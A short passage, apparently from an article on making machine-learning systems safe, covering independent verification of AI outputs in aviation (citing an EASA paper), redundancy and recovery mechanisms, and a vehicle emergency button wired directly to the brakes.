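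Independent checks and backups can also reduce the need to rely on the network. In its September paper, EASA proposes that aviation organisations' AI tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Delseny and colleagues recommend redundancy and recovery mechanisms for critical systems because no training set covers everything that could happen. In the vehicle, engineers could wire the emergency button directly to the brakes, with a separate switch for maintenance, so an emergency stop would work even if the network failed.
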